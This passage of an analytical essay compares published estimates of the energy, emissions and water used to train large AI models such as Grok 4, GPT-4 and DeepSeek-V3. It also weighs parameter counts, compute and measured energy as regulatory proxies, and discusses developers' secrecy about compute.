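246 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The factor of 2.03 covers equipment other than the GPUs, 1.2 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), and 0.75 is the share of peak power that training typically draws. The 0.75 figure agrees well with Newkirk and colleagues' server measurements. xAI's data centre in Memphis ran on natural gas, which emitted 0.49 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, or about 154,000 tonnes in total. Epoch AI also estimated water use at 750 million litres.

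The power factors are reasonably well grounded, but the GPU-hours are not. Epoch AI based the hours largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and on assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received than Grok 3. If the true number of GPU-hours were half as large, the energy, carbon and water would also be half as large.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model, less than half of Epoch AI's figure, even though the report draws on Epoch AI's data. Removing the factor of 2.03 from Epoch AI's calculation would leave about 76,000 tonnes, so a different treatment of server overhead might explain most of the gap. Both estimates could be far off. For GPT-4, the AI Index gives 5,184 tonnes, about a third of the 15,000 tonnes in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*.

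Some estimates are even more indirect. According to the AI Index, Epoch AI calculates compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and training data. If it has neither, it can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. An energy figure based on this inference assumes that better scores mean more training, but efficient models are meant to score better without more training. The CLEER estimates of the energy models consume in use have a similar weakness.

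The AI Index also plots emissions against parameter counts. Larger models usually emitted more, but DeepSeek-V3 is an exception. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its training emitted an estimated 597 tonnes, a fifteenth of the 8,930 tonnes for the smaller Llama 3.1 405B.

### Proxies against measured energy

Simple proxies have advantages for a regulator. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public. Before training starts, developers can predict compute from the model's design and the planned amount of text, but they can only forecast energy use. The 10²⁵ threshold can therefore operate in advance, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross it.

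But parameter counts have this advantage only if developers publish them. The AI Index reports that published counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, largely because frontier labs stopped reporting them, while estimated training compute kept rising. Someone looking only at the published sizes might think that growth had stopped.

Compute has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reflect how efficient the hardware is. BLOOM's training took more FLOPs than GPT-3's but 63% less electricity, so rules that recorded only FLOPs would make BLOOM's run look more energy-intensive. This is the best reason for the Act to ask for energy first.

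Large developers have little reason to object that measuring is expensive, because their clusters already record GPU-hours and power. Small companies that rent their hardware have a stronger objection, though the form's "N/A" option is a crude way to help them.

Secrecy is the more serious objection. Companies spend heavily on computing infrastructure, and Wan and colleagues think that many see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret. A rival that knows which chips a company used can convert its training energy into approximate FLOPs and then estimate the scale of the training run. But outsiders already publish such estimates, and the index asks for only one significant digit, which would add little to them. The Act also keeps the reported figures confidential.

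Wan and colleagues also point out that companies facing the same pressures behave very differently, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. One company declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for a business serving enterprises, but the two companies with full marks on compute also serve mainly enterprises. Their example is not conclusive, because IBM's model in the index, Granite 3.3, is far smaller than the models from OpenAI or Google, and a rival would learn much less about the frontier from its compute.
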